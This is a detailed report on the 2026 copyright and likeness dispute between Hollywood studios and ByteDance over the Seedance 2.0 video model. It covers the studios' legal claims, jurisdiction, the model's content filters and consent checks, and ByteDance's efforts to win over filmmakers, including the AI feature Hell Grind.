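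The first two steps are plausible but harder to prove than the letters suggest. A model that draws Grogu when given only his name must have learned from pictures of him, but those could have been trailers, fan drawings or photographs of toys. This uncertainty may not help ByteDance much against a claim about the character, because an unlicensed drawing of Grogu still copies Disney's character, but the source is crucial to a claim that ByteDance copied a particular film.

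Uploads weaken the inference further, because a perfect copy of the silver gown might have come from a *Bridgerton* still that the user supplied. Without the prompt and the uploaded files, nobody outside ByteDance can tell. The MPA was relying on videos "publicly attributed to Seedance". The studios suing MiniMax had better evidence, because they knew what their lawyers had typed. According to Loeb & Loeb, they alleged that the results often contained costumes, accessories and background details that were not in the prompts.

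Smith fairly asked why ByteDance had not included guardrails from the start if it could add them so quickly and easily after a few letters. Warner Bros. thought this fit a familiar pattern in which AI companies infringe while it brings them publicity, then add protections once lawyers get involved. The Decoder's *Hollywood's MPA calls Bytedance's Seedance 2.0 a machine built for "systemic infringement"* (2026) commented that OpenAI had done this more than once. However, in the Grokster case, the Supreme Court treated the failure to filter as supporting evidence of intent, and said it would not be enough on its own if a product had substantial lawful uses.

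Netflix may have had that other evidence. If BytePlus did advertise Seedance with *Bridgerton* clips, its ads resemble those that supported the secondary infringement claim against MiniMax.

### ByteDance's reply

ByteDance told the press on 15 and 16 February that it respected intellectual property rights and had "heard the concerns regarding Seedance 2.0". It said it was "taking steps to strengthen current safeguards" against the unauthorised use of intellectual property and likeness "by users".

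The last two words put the responsibility on users, which the MPA objected to in its letter. "Current" implies that Seedance had safeguards at launch, which Sony and the MPA denied. ByteDance did not describe the old or new safeguards, and gave no date for the new ones.

Information Age asked ByteDance whether it had used copyrighted material to train the model, but the company did not answer. Its statement addressed likeness and outputs in general terms, but not the studios' demands that it remove their works from the training data. Meeting those demands would be much more expensive than filtering outputs. ByteDance can add a filter to a finished model in days, but the only reliable way to remove a studio's films from a model that has already learned from them is to train it again.

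Warner Bros. was the most encouraging of the studios. Smith called the promise "a promising indication that we may resolve this dispute business to business". He was writing to John Rogovin, ByteDance's general counsel, who used to hold the same job at Warner Bros., and reminded him that these were the properties he had "spent many years protecting".

The MPA wanted "far more than general statements" and gave ByteDance until 27 February to confirm in writing what specific steps it had taken. Safeguards reached users with the wider release that spring.

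### Could a US court reach Seedance?

In mid-February, Seedance 2.0 was officially available only in China. According to Information Age, people used it through Jianying, the Chinese version of CapCut, and needed a Douyin account. These limits made a US lawsuit harder.

Even delivering court papers in China can take up to two years under the Hague Convention, the treaty on sending legal documents abroad. PetaPixel's *Hollywood is Freaking Out, But ByteDance Says it is Curbing AI Video* quoted the lawyer Aaron Moss, who pointed out that the studios were still trying to serve their complaint on MiniMax this way five months after suing. The MiniMax case moved faster than that, and the court ruled on the motion to dismiss eight months after the studios sued.

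The court also needs jurisdiction over the company. In the MiniMax case, no single state had general authority over the defendants, so the judge looked at their contacts with the whole country, and the trademark application was enough. Loeb & Loeb also described a third failed objection, MiniMax's argument that the studios had not shown they owned copyrights in the characters separately from the films. The court cited *DC Comics v. Towle*, an earlier case about replica Batmobiles, and found that the complaint listed dozens of characters distinctive enough to qualify.

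ByteDance has more obvious American connections than MiniMax, including its stake in TikTok's US joint venture. But these connections generally have to relate to the dispute, and TikTok's US business has little to do with training or running Seedance. The BytePlus posts that Netflix complained about would be more relevant, particularly if the company aimed them at American customers. The MiniMax ruling came three months after the studios wrote their letters, so none of this was settled at the time.

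Moss thought the "more fundamental question" was whether US copyright law could meaningfully reach a service not available in the United States. A court may have power over a company and still find that American law does not cover what the company did, because the Copyright Act generally applies only to infringement inside the country. This limit affects the three complaints differently.

The training claim looks like the hardest one for the studios to win. If ByteDance copied the films onto servers in China, the studios would be asking a US court to apply US law to copying done abroad. They would need to show that some of the copying took place in the United States, and ByteDance has not disclosed where it trained the model. Paramount considered this claim self-evident, but an American court could have rejected it before the others, without ruling on fair use.

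The output claim was stronger, but only for some of the videos. A user in Shanghai who generates a video of Spider-Man makes the copy in China. If the clip then reaches Americans through X, there may be infringement in the United States, but the person who posted it is a more obvious defendant than ByteDance. The studios would have a stronger case over clips that ByteDance's own accounts had shown to Americans, or over videos generated for American customers. There may have been some of the latter. Information Age reported that developers outside China might be able to get access through third-party API providers, and one user who posted a clip on 11 February credited an outside app called ChatCut. Netflix's demand to cut off third parties was therefore relevant to this claim.

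The studios had a stronger copyright case over characters than over stories. Kimberlee Weatherall, a law professor at the University of Sydney, told Information Age that 15 seconds was perhaps too short to infringe a plot, but that characters such as Spider-Man are based on underlying artworks. She was more worried about the people in the videos than about Disney. She said that imitation can cause personal and emotional harm, and that private individuals as well as stars may have legitimate complaints.

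The law on likeness claims varies by state, and SAG-AFTRA's contracts do not fill the gaps. Duncan Crabtree-Ireland, the union's chief negotiator, told The New York Times that no studio or streaming company that had signed the contracts could have produced the rooftop fight without the actors' specific, informed consent. But the contracts do not bind outside developers that have not signed them.

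When ByteDance released Seedance in the United States later that spring, much of the territorial problem went away for new outputs, but it remained for any training that had already taken place in China.

### Tokyo and Washington

The Japanese government had reacted on 13 February, the same day as Disney. Users had been posting videos with Japanese characters, including one in which Ultraman, the hero of a long-running television series, fights Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi. The economic security minister, Kimi Onoda, said that the use of copyrighted material without permission "cannot be overlooked". According to Jiji Press' *Japan Minister Onoda Raps ByteDance’s New AI Video Model* (2026), the government planned to find out what was happening and work with the company on improvements. Kwaak (2026) described this more forcefully in *ByteDance faces Japan scrutiny over AI clips using copyrighted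 characters*, writing that the government had directed ByteDance to act on illegal content. In both accounts, the government had not yet decided that the company broke the law.

US Senators Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, and Peter Welch, a Vermont Democrat, wrote to ByteDance's chief executive, Liang Rubo, on 16 March. They told him to shut Seedance down immediately and remove unlicensed material from the company's data. They called the promise of stronger safeguards "a delay tactic". Senator Blackburn's office (2026) published the letter the next day. The letter has no legal force, though Blackburn chaired the Senate subcommittee on privacy, technology and the law.

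The senators' most striking example came from a content creator who had put a shot from the racing film *F1* beside a near-exact Seedance copy and claimed that Seedance had reproduced the film's most expensive shot for nine cents. The senators did not say whether the creator had given Seedance the original shot to copy. If the creator had, the example shows how cheaply a user can infringe with the tool but is not evidence of how it was trained. The senators also accused ByteDance of bringing Seedance "into American markets" with no effort to protect copyright, although ByteDance had not yet officially released it in the United States.

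### Whether anyone sued

The senators wrote that ByteDance faced "massive litigation risk", but on 6 March the European Commission IP Helpdesk's *Seedance 2.0 sparks a backlash in the film studio industry* (2026) reported no notable lawsuits over Seedance. It described a dispute conducted through letters and public pressure. The OECD's *ByteDance Deploys AI Video Generator Seedance 2.0 Amid Copyright Concerns* (2026) also recorded no legal action as of 26 March, though this is weaker evidence because the entry is an AI-generated summary.

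The studios had reasons to wait before suing. ByteDance had answered them, whereas MiniMax had continued as before. Disney had recently got two other companies to make changes without going to court. A suit filed in February would also have started with the argument about territory, where the studios were weakest.

It is harder to establish whether any studio sued later in 2026. The MPA signed a copyright agreement with ByteDance in August, which makes a suit by an MPA member less likely but not impossible.

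## March and April 2026: the delayed launch, the safeguards and the US release

ByteDance had planned to release Seedance 2.0 outside China in mid-March 2026, but postponed it because of the dispute with the studios. By 25 March CapCut, the company's video editor, was offering the model to paying users in seven countries, and on 7 April it added the United States. This version blocked uploads of real faces and had filters against famous characters. ByteDance released it without an agreement with the studios.

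### The postponement

The Information's *ByteDance Suspends Launch of Video AI Model After Copyright Disputes With Hollywood* (2026) first reported the suspension on 14 March, citing two people with direct knowledge. Reuters wrote in *ByteDance suspends launch of video AI model after copyright disputes* (2026) that it could not immediately verify the report. Caixin's *ByteDance Halts Global Rollout of Seedance 2.0 Amid Copyright Dispute* (2026) confirmed the pause on 16 March, citing sources close to the company.

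ByteDance originally planned to sell API access to businesses through BytePlus and give consumers a separate app, according to The Decoder's *Hollywood copyright complaints force Bytedance to shelve global launch*. ByteDance's lawyers were now working through the disputes while its engineers built safeguards.

Some safeguards were already in place for users in China. Around the February launch, Sixth Tone reported that the system blocked uploads of celebrities' faces and required people to verify their identity before generating videos of themselves. On 15 February Li Liang, a vice president of Douyin, announced on Weibo that Seedance would temporarily stop generating realistic faces and protected characters, according to an AI-generated timeline that Caixin attached to its article. By contrast, the statement ByteDance gave the foreign press that day described no particular measure.

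By March, paying users in China were complaining that the filters rejected harmless prompts much more often. ByteDance also limited corporate customers to content for distribution within China, and reportedly wanted a commitment of at least 10 million yuan ($1.45 million) before it would negotiate.

### Seven countries, then the United States

CapCut's *Unlocking New Creative Possibilities with Dreamina Seedance 2.0* (2026) gives the order of the release:

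| Date | Where CapCut added Seedance 2.0 |
| --- | --- |
| By 25 March | Indonesia, the Philippines, Thailand, Vietnam, Malaysia, Brazil and Mexico |
| 25 March | More countries in Africa, South America and the Middle East |
| 28 March | More countries in those regions, and in Europe |
| 31 March | Japan |
| 7 April | United States |

(The dates may be a day out in some time zones. The Standard's *ByteDance quietly rolls out SeeDance 2.0 globally* put CapCut's post on X about the second group on Thursday 26 March.)

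Consumers abroad waited perhaps ten days longer than ByteDance had intended, and got a feature inside CapCut instead of a separate app. CapCut reports more than 400 million monthly users, but only paying users could use Seedance, and at first only some of them. ByteDance also had a commercial reason to hurry, because OpenAI had announced the same week that it was ending Sora.

The early lists of countries did not include the United States or India. Other platforms that announced Seedance in the week before the US release also excluded Americans, according to the film-making site No Film School. When CapCut added the United States, it announced the same safeguards as elsewhere and warned that the model might take some time to reach everyone. The release came three weeks after Senators Blackburn and Welch told ByteDance to shut Seedance down.

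### What each safeguard does

CapCut said its safety and intellectual property teams had tested the model with an outside red-teaming partner, a company that tries to make a system break its own rules. CapCut did not name the partner or give any results.

The broadest safeguard prevents users from making videos out of images or clips that contain real faces. This addresses the likeness complaint, because nobody can use a photograph of an actor as a reference. Because it applies to every real face, it also protects private individuals, and ByteDance doesn't need a list of celebrities.

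If Robinson made the rooftop fight clip by uploading photographs of Pitt and Cruise, CapCut would now refuse them. If he only typed two lines, another check would have to catch the clip. CapCut says it blocks prompts that violate its policies and uses software to review generated videos before users see them.

Software may also struggle to tell a photograph of a real woman from a good generated picture of an invented one. BytePlus banned all realistic human faces as source material, according to The Decoder's *Bytedance rolls out Seedance 2.0 to 100+ countries*. Under that rule, users could not put a realistic picture of the fictional lighthouse keeper in the yellow coat directly into a prompt either.

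The filters against protected characters address the output claim. CapCut describes them only as "advanced technologies", but under its general rules for AI features, it checks the prompt and any uploaded material, and then the finished clip. The check on the finished clip matters more to the studios, because a clip that shows Spider-Man is a copy regardless of the prompt or files used to make it.

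Any such filter makes mistakes in both directions. Suppose that 1 request in 100 would infringe, and that a filter catches 95 percent of those but wrongly refuses 5 percent of the others. Out of 10,000 requests:

infringing requests stopped = 0.95 × 100 = 95

harmless requests refused = 0.05 × 9,900 = 495

About five in six refusals would then affect people who had done nothing wrong, and the filter would still let through five infringing clips. The numbers are invented, but they illustrate how a fairly accurate filter could produce the complaints heard in China. Loosening the filter would please filmmakers but let through more infringing clips.

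The filter also needs some record of who has permission. CapCut promised to block "unauthorized" generation but did not explain how a studio's employee could get clearance to storyboard scenes with the studio's superhero.

Watermarks and content credentials identify a clip but don't prevent anyone from making it. A visible watermark is meant for viewers, some of whom might have mistaken the rooftop fight for real footage. It does little for a copyright owner, because a labelled clip of Spider-Man is still a copy. Filmmakers also would not want a mark in the corner of a finished scene.

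An invisible watermark changes the picture too slightly for people to notice, but in a pattern that matching software can detect. CapCut says its version will help identify Seedance clips even after someone has altered them or shared them elsewhere. The watermark could have settled some arguments in February, when the MPA had to rely on what people posting the clips said about them. But CapCut said it would help "us" identify content, so a studio might have to ask ByteDance whether a clip came from its model.

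C2PA content credentials, a technical standard named after the industry coalition behind it, let outsiders check a video's origin for themselves. The software that makes the video writes a record of its origin, calculates a short fingerprint of its contents, and signs both with a secret key. Anyone can use the matching public key to confirm who signed the record. If someone has since changed the video, its fingerprint will no longer match the signed one. However, the record is separate from the picture, so a website may drop it when processing an upload. An invisible watermark is more likely to survive that processing.

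European Union rules were another reason, besides Hollywood, to add these marks. The Next Web's *ByteDance adds watermarking and IP guardrails to Seedance 2.0* (2026) pointed out that the rules, then due to take effect in August, would require AI companies to add machine-readable marks to their output.

CapCut also promised to monitor for infringing material, take reports from users in the app and work directly with rights holders. Takedowns often come after many people have seen a clip. The Next Web argued that ByteDance was well placed to enforce copyright because it makes the model, owns the editor and controls TikTok. That argument is weaker in the United States, where ByteDance has only a minority stake in TikTok. The rooftop fight video spread on X, where ByteDance can only request removal.

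### Working with a consenting actor

CapCut applied the block even when an actor had consented, so a director with a signed contract could not get around it. CapCut called this a restriction for the "initial rollout", which suggests it expected to relax the rule later.

BytePlus gave approved business customers two alternatives, one of which was a library of more than 10,000 virtual people whose faces require nobody's permission. The library would suit an advertisement that needs a generic character. It is less useful for a feature film, partly because other customers can choose the same virtual person.

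The other was to prove that a real person had agreed. CnTechPost's *ByteDance opens Seedance 2.0 API globally as OpenAI retreats* (2026) reported in April that users could authorise a face through the service's control panel. Two companies that connect customers to Seedance have published instructions for this: the reseller APIYI, in *Asset Library*, and ComfyUI, which makes software for assembling image and video tools, in *Unlock Seedance 2.0 Real Human Video Generation*. Together they describe roughly these steps:

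1. The director's company opens a session and sends the actor a link.
2. The actor logs in to a personal Volcano Engine account and passes a live face check. Bad lighting or an awkward camera angle can cause it to fail.
3. The system creates a group for that actor, and the company submits pictures or clips to it.
4. Software compares the face in each new picture with the one it verified. If they match, the director can use the picture as a reference input, and the actor does not have to repeat the check.

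This protects actors much better than a box in which the director promises that the actor has agreed. But the face check establishes only that the actor took part and that the pictures show the same person, not what the actor agreed to. SAG-AFTRA's standard is specific, informed consent, so the director would still need a contract that sets out the scenes, the payment and how long the permission lasts. The contract is even more important because the company can keep adding pictures after the first check. A live check also excludes dead actors, even when their estates have agreed.

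The official route may have been too expensive for small productions. In August, APIYI (2026) wrote that customers without a framework agreement had to pay a six-figure sum in yuan each year (about $15,000 to $147,000) for the private library that holds approved faces. APIYI was advertising the same library for free, so it had an interest in making the official price look high. It also wrote that all photorealistic faces have to go through the library. The filmmaker could add the lighthouse keeper as a virtual person, which would avoid the face check but not the extra step of using the library.

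### Access through other companies

Seedance was also available outside CapCut. BytePlus offered the API in more than 100 countries, initially excluding the United States, and CnTechPost dated the full opening to 14 April. Other companies built Seedance into their own products. *ByteDance Bids for Video Leadership* described it as unclear whether CapCut's safeguards also covered videos people generated with those products.

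Similar limits on faces do seem to have applied often. BytePlus had its own ban on realistic faces, and APIYI and ComfyUI both send customers through a ByteDance identity check. Documentation from the internet company Cloudflare includes a setting for virtual people from the approved library. HeyGen, which makes digital doubles of its customers, promoted Seedance alongside its own system for verifying identity and consent, so protection there depends at least partly on HeyGen's checks. These are all companies' descriptions of their own products, and APIYI's notice dates from August, so they are limited evidence of what every reseller did in April.

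There is less evidence about protections for characters and about labels. BytePlus had filters meant to block copyrighted content, but it is unclear whether they matched CapCut's. CnTechPost mentioned visible watermarks and C2PA credentials only for the overseas version of the API. CapCut's reporting button doesn't help with clips made on other sites. These gaps matter because Netflix had demanded that ByteDance cut off third parties' access, and ByteDance was now expanding it.

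### Whether the filters worked

The Next Web reported on 31 March that outside testers had found prompts that still produced characters evoking a real person or a copyrighted figure without exactly reproducing them. It did not name the testers or say how often the filters failed. It may also have understated the problem by treating these characters as less than copies, since a close imitation can also infringe.

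The filters also interfered with legitimate work. Zhang and colleagues encountered refusals and damaged faces in their reference test. A filmmaker could plausibly lose usable shots to the safeguards while someone else got an imitation of a famous character past them.

In August, Deadline reported on more favourable research, which found that Seedance 2.5 was blocking copies of Hollywood work, according to WorldPing's *Seedance 2.5 Is Now Blocking Hollywood Rip-Offs*. That was a newer model, so the finding is weak evidence of what CapCut's users could generate in April.

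### The complaint about training

The spring safeguards partly addressed both the output and likeness complaints. They evidently did not satisfy the studios, since the MPA went on to negotiate an agreement to protect their intellectual property. *ByteDance agrees to reel in its AI models to protect Hollywood IPs* (Chen, 2026) reported the agreement in August.

The safeguards did not address the complaint about training. In early March, the European Commission's IP Helpdesk had identified two questions for ByteDance, which were what data it used to train Seedance and what safeguards prevented close copies. CapCut's announcement partly answered the second but did not mention training data. Filters on prompts and finished clips leave the model unchanged, so Seedance could presumably still generate Spider-Man if ByteDance switched the filters off.

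The filters might still help ByteDance defend the training in court. Under Sag's test for fair use, a service that reliably blocks copies has a stronger defense than Seedance had in February. But the studios could cite the February clips as evidence of what the model had learned.

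## April to July 2026: how ByteDance courted filmmakers

From April 2026, ByteDance and its partners promoted Seedance to filmmakers in person, first in Santa Monica, then at Cannes and at a conference on Amazon's studio lot. ByteDance gave selected filmmakers free use of the model and reportedly discussed paying for films. By July, several directors planned to work with it. *Hell Grind*, a 95-minute fantasy from a company that sells access to Seedance, got the most attention of the finished features.

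### The Los Angeles Times report

Much of the public evidence for this campaign comes from one article, which Nilesh Christopher wrote for the Los Angeles Times in July. It also ran as the Miami Herald's *China-backed AI tool behind fake Brad Pitt fight making Hollywood inroads*. Christopher attributed some of the claims to named people and made the others in the newspaper's own voice:

| Claim | On whose word |
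| --- | --- |
| A US launch in Santa Monica, with a host linked to the Chinese government | The newspaper's |
| Hiring for 100 open roles | The newspaper's |
| A caviar party at Cannes, and panels at the conference AI on the Lot | The newspaper's |
| Deals with several independent filmmakers and artists | The newspaper's, without terms |
| Private talks about financing AI films | The newspaper's, without titles or sums |
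| Free monthly credits and unreleased features for testers | The newspaper's, with one filmmaker as an example |
| A $2 million price for studios that want unrestricted access | Jason Zada, a director who uses Seedance |
| Studios quietly tolerating a tool they have not approved | Joel Kuwahara, animation producer on early seasons of *The Simpsons* |
| Seedance as the most powerful video generator on the market | Peter Csathy, an entertainment and AI business adviser |

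ByteDance declined to comment on its US expansion. Organisers and guests gave their own accounts of the events, but the deals and financing talks are much harder to check.

The significance of the 100 jobs is unclear. Christopher did not say what or where they were, although The Decoder's *Hollywood wants Seedance banned and reportedly also wants to keep using it* described them as US openings when it retold the story. A hundred more people would be a small addition to a company of ByteDance's size, but a big team if they were all selling one video model to filmmakers.

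### The Santa Monica premiere

The event that Christopher called the US launch took place on 17 April. CapCut had already been offering Seedance to Americans for ten days, so the event was more of an introduction to the film business. The organisers' press release, EIN Presswire's *Seedance 2.0 Premieres in Hollywood* (2026), put attendance at more than 600. The invitation page, YOYWOW Space's *Seedance 2.0 Official US Premiere & Showcase*, shows 405 attendees, though some guests may not have registered there.

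BytePlus supplied the keynote speakers. Terry Wang, who runs its work with industry partners, presented Seedance as a tool for professionals rather than hobbyists. John Gaeta, who won an Academy Award for his effects in *The Matrix*, called it "the first model I've touched where the physics doesn't lie to you". Approved guests could try the model and got accounts with free credits. That afternoon, 80 people had used it to make 23 short films in a little over four hours, and the organisers gave a trophy to one of the films, *DEEP*.

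Eight weeks after the MPA's letter, the organisers also held a panel on protecting rights holders. Speakers described the watermarks, the block on faces and the character filters, and demonstrated a version of the safeguards for businesses. According to the press release, a company called Hollo.AI helped develop the character protection, and the audience included people from talent agencies and studios that had been vocal about likeness. The release names none of them.

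Some of ByteDance's marketing claims went well beyond what the model could do. The release describes a "Neural Physics Engine" that enforces real-world rules for gravity, light and fluids, but ByteDance's technical report lists implausible motion among the model's faults. It also advertised 2K clips and 4K output, although the model had launched two months earlier with a maximum of 720p. ByteDance began 4K trials with 20 studios and directors only in October, using a later version, according to EconoTimes' *ByteDance Gives 20 Global Studios and Directors Access to Seedance 2.5 4K* (2026).

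### The hosts and the Chinese government

Christopher did not name the group linked to the Chinese government or explain the link. According to the publicity, the hosts were Creator Space LA, the Santa Monica production studio where the event took place, and YOYWOW Space, a reseller of BytePlus services. The studio's announcement on PRLog (2026) also names YOYWOW Space as the presenter.

If Christopher meant YOYWOW Space, the nearest link is through Zheng Wang, one of its founders. His Asia TV Forum speaker profile lists him as a director of the China Radio, Film & Television Exchanges Association. He is also an executive director of a committee in a national federation of Chinese broadcasting organisations.

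A second link is YoyWow, a Shenzhen company with nearly the same name. Its co-founder Crystal Wu, profiled in Asia TV Forum's *Crystal Wu*, spoke on a panel at the premiere. YoyWow distributes and promotes Chinese programmes abroad. Its entry in YouTube's partner directory, *Yoywow Co., Ltd*, lists the state broadcaster CCTV among its clients and describes the company as committed to promoting Chinese content, brands and culture worldwide.

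Official bodies have evidently approved of this work. YoyWow was authorised to support overseas livestreams of the Spring Festival Gala, the Chinese New Year broadcast, according to Shenzhen Daily's *Chinese films, TV series win hearts and screens overseas* (2024). It exhibited at a culture fair in Shenzhen as "a representative company of China's cultural export", as Chen Siyuan put it in *Meet China's new global hit at ICIF*.

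None of this shows that the state owns or directs either company. A business that sells Chinese television abroad could hardly avoid dealing with state broadcasters. YOYWOW Space also had a commercial reason to hold the event, because it resells BytePlus services. "Linked to the Chinese government" is loosely accurate, but readers could easily take it to mean that Beijing was behind the launch, for which there is no good evidence.

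### The Cannes summit and Luc Besson's film

The caviar party at Cannes in May appears only in Christopher's article. ByteDance's Volcano Engine held a summit on AI film-making during the festival, and accounts of it are fuller. The Chinese newspaper Science and Technology Daily (科技日报) covered it in *AI模型进入全球影视工业链路* (2026), roughly "AI models enter the global film production chain".

Jia Zhangke, one of China's best-known directors, told the summit that Seedance now kept characters and spaces consistent, which had been a problem before. He compared using AI to a writer switching from pen and paper to a computer, and said he hoped to make a film with the model. Duncan McWilliam, the founder of the effects company Outpost VFX, was more interested in using it for planning. He said that in ordinary production each department works in turn from its own understanding of the film, and information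 gets lost. Seedance, he said, might let all of them see a version of a scene before anyone shoots it.

That second use is less ambitious, and probably easier for a studio's lawyers to approve, because the generated pictures don't have to appear in the film.

The most famous name at the summit was Luc Besson, the French director of *The Fifth Element*. SEEN, a studio he co-founded, announced that it would use Seedance to make an animated film, *The Furious Five*. SEEN's chief executive, Guillaume Lacroix, told the audience that Besson would direct it, according to Huanqiu, a Chinese news site. TechNode (2026) described Besson only as "reportedly attached".

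Lacroix said that conventional animation takes four to five years. SEEN plans to film actors performing and have the model turn the footage into animation, which would remove the need for a motion-capture stage and green screen. An actor would still decide how a character moves, so the model's task would be easier than inventing a performance from text. Aron Peterson suspected that the rooftop fight was made in a similar way.

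### Which films were really "at Cannes"

Publicity for Seedance films tended not to distinguish clearly between the Cannes Film Festival, the Marché du Film and events that other companies held in the town at the same time. The festival selects films for its own programme. The Marché, a trade market where companies buy and sell films, runs alongside it and makes separate selections.

| Film | Where it played | Status |
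| --- | --- | --- |
| *The Golden Tomb Seeker* and *Series Tower* | A showcase of vertical dramas at the Marché du Film | Market selection |
| *Hell Grind* | Private preview on the Vieux Port, 16 May; premiere at the Cinema Olympia, 21 May | Outside event |

Vertical dramas are stories in an upright format for phones. The Chinese platform Chushou AI made both of these with Seedance. They were among 21 works that the organisers chose from more than 1,000 submissions, according to Chang, in *ByteDance AI films shake up Cannes as TikTok owner challenges Hollywood norms*. Science and Technology Daily called it the first official Cannes screening of a Chinese drama made entirely with AI, but "official" is a stretch because the works were selected for the market.

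The newspaper also counted eight Seedance films at the festival but named only *Hell Grind*, so its figure is little help in working out where the others played. Tubefilter's *At Cannes, ByteDance brings generative AI films into the market* (2026) used the safer phrase "in and around Cannes".

*Hell Grind* caused the most confusion about its connection to Cannes. No Film School's *Watch the Trailer for the AI Sci-Fi Heist Feature Film* quoted billing that described it as "now screening at the Cannes Film Festival", and The Wall Street Journal also said it debuted there. A festival spokesperson told the website Futurism that the film was not part of the official programme and that third parties had organised the screening, The A.V. Club reported. According to Chang, it premiered at an AI film summit on the sidelines of the festival. The film site World of Reel said it was in the festival's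 market instead, but agreed that it was not a festival selection.

### *Hell Grind*

The film follows four street thieves whose failed robbery opens a portal to the underworld. Aitore Zholdaskali directed it and wrote it with Adilkhan Yerzhanov, and most of the team of 15 worked in Almaty, Kazakhstan. The producer was Higgsfield, a San Francisco company that gives customers access to video models from Google, Kling and ByteDance and does not build its own, according to *字节 Seedance 爆火背后，藏着一只 50 亿美元的独角兽* from the Chinese technology site TMTPost. Chang credited the film to Seedance, but CGMagazine's *Meet Hell Grind, The First Feature Film* also lists two Higgsfield tools, Soul Cinema and Soul Cast, so the film was probably not made with Seedance alone.

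Higgsfield gave Screen Daily unusually useful figures for the first 25 minutes, which took 16,181 generated clips to produce 253 finished shots:

16,181 ÷ 253 ≈ 64 attempts per shot

That is nearly 30 times the 2.3 attempts that ByteDance's scores for motion alone suggested. A shot in a feature also has to match the shots around it and put the right people in the right places. Some shots with several characters needed hundreds of attempts. Alex Mashrabov, Higgsfield's chief executive, said "there is definitely a feeling of a slot machine".

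Each attempt produced about 15 seconds of video, according to the Wall Street Journal article that The A.V. Club quoted. That comes to about 67 hours of footage for 25 minutes of film:

16,181 × 15 seconds ≈ 243,000 seconds ≈ 67 hours

So somebody still had to review many attempts and choose among them. The prompts averaged 3,000 words, so with that many attempts the team must have reused most of the text from one prompt to the next or had software write some of it.

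Higgsfield said the film cost under $500,000, including about $400,000 for computing. If the rest of the film needed attempts at the same rate, the whole film took about 61,500 attempts, or roughly $6.50 of computing each. Zada estimates that 15 seconds of high-definition video costs $5, so the budget is at least believable.

The publicized schedule and savings are more doubtful. The 14 days covered only making the images, after the filmmakers had spent several years developing the idea and script. The comparison with a $50 million conventional film is Mashrabov's own estimate, and it assumes that audiences would accept the AI film as a substitute.

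Reviewers mostly disliked *Hell Grind*. John Bleasdale called it a "95-minute sizzle reel" full of clichés. He argued that it only had to be cheap and good enough, because its purpose was to bring business to a company valued at $1.4 billion. A summary of another review, by Bolies, in *'Hell Grind' AI-Generated Film Premieres at Cannes*, mentions technical limitations and people who look not quite human. The A.V. Club and World of Reel were just as hostile, but they based their judgments on the trailer.

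Chuck Russell, the director of *The Mask*, saw early footage of the film and told Screen Daily that it was the first time he had found the characters in an AI film charming. Russell had no creative role in the film, but his new company had just partnered with Higgsfield.

### AI on the Lot, free credits and the $2 million price

Later in May, ByteDance hosted panels about Seedance at AI on the Lot, a conference at Amazon's studio in Culver City. Amazon belongs to the MPA, which was still in dispute with ByteDance. Zada, who co-founded the AI studio Secret Level, writes in the studio's *Last Week, Everything Changed* (2026) that the conference drew thousands of people, up from a few hundred in one room when it began a few years earlier.

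ByteDance also built ties with individual filmmakers. Christopher reported that it gave independent creators and AI studios free monthly credits and unreleased features in return for testing the models and telling ByteDance what worked. They could also use Seedance for their own films, which advertised it. This is a cheap way to find faults that a laboratory test would miss. But some of the most enthusiastic users get the product free, so their praise is weaker evidence of its quality.

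Financing films, which ByteDance has discussed, would go further. A finished film is a better advertisement for an AI video company than a 15-second clip, and ByteDance would not be the first to finance one. Higgsfield produced *Hell Grind*, and the software company Artlist is paying for Zada's next feature. Luma, an American maker of video models, has funded a production company that teaches filmmakers to use Luma's tools.

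Studios reportedly got a different offer. Zada, who runs a small studio, told Christopher that demand was so high that ByteDance had been quoting some major studios $2 million for unrestricted special access. The article does not explain how he knew, name a studio that received the quote or report that anyone paid.

It is also unclear what "unrestricted" means. At Zada's price of $5 a clip, $2 million would buy 400,000 clips, enough for about six films at the rate *Hell Grind* used them. A studio making one film would therefore be paying mostly for something else, perhaps faster service, higher usage limits, or freedom from the filters on faces and characters, which a studio might want in order to use its own actors and superheroes. In that last case, ByteDance would be charging studios to lift protections they had demanded, but this is a guess based on one second-hand remark.

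### How three filmmakers worked

Zada's feature, *Terrarium*, is a horror film he is making with Steven Schneider, a producer of *Paranormal Activity*. It is a hybrid AI film, which will combine footage of real actors or places with generated footage. Christopher's article gives inconsistent accounts of how much will be generated. It reports Zada saying that Seedance will generate the entire film, but then describes his plan to shoot real actors on a soundstage and decide later which parts to generate. The second account fits the plans for live action in Los Angeles that he described to Giardina in *'Paranormal Activity' Producer Steven Schneider, Artlist and Secret Level Reveal Plans*.

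A conventional director works from a finished script and watches each day's footage, the "dailies", to see what went wrong. Fixing a bad scene may mean bringing everyone back to the set. Zada writes, casts, prompts and edits at the same time. He generates a version of a scene, watches it as his dailies, rewrites the script and generates the scene again. He told Christopher that he could start from a very detailed outline and characters and keep the rest "a bit more fluid". This works only because another attempt costs little. Scenes with real actors will be harder to change, so he will be less able to work this way as he shoots more of *Terrarium* on the soundstage.

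It is uncertain how much *Terrarium* will depend on Seedance. In its description of the film, Artlist says its own AI platform powers the production and does not mention Seedance. Both accounts could be right if Zada uses Seedance for particular shots and Artlist's software to organise the work. Artlist also calls the film "fully union-compliant", whereas Zada told Giardina that the directors' and actors' guilds would be covered but other departments would be non-union.

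The film was also less advanced than some of the publicity suggested. Zada wrote on 1 June that it was "in production right now", but in July he described it in *Exciting News* (Zada, 2026) as in pre-production, and his method had not yet produced a feature.

Kavan Cardoza had more to show. He makes *The Chronicle of Bones*, a fantasy series with half a dozen storylines, by himself, and releases an episode of up to 30 minutes on YouTube each month. Episodes average 3 million views. Christopher presented him as one of the filmmakers in the tester programme. For a character called "the last lost boy", he worked like this:

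1. He photographed himself in a three-faced mask and a tattered brown jacket.
2. He used the photographs as reference inputs to generate a stylised character, and gave it a personality and a backstory.
3. He fed the new pictures back into Seedance, so that the character would look the same in each clip.
4. He repeated the process for the rest of the cast.

Because the costume is real, Cardoza can photograph the back of the jacket and give the model a reference for it. The mask may also have helped him avoid the block on real faces, depending on what access he had as a tester.

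Cardoza said he had become completely dependent on Seedance because it solved character consistency. Kling did better than Seedance on consistency in the test by Wei and colleagues, but they used fixed scripts, while Cardoza prepares his references carefully and can throw away bad clips.

His other reason is that he can't afford Brad Pitt, who he said would cost $5 million to $20 million, and he expects to get a synthetic actor just as good in the future. SAG-AFTRA has condemned synthetic performers, so using one could become a problem if he sells the series to a major studio, as he aims to. He has copyrighted his script and characters with a sale in mind.

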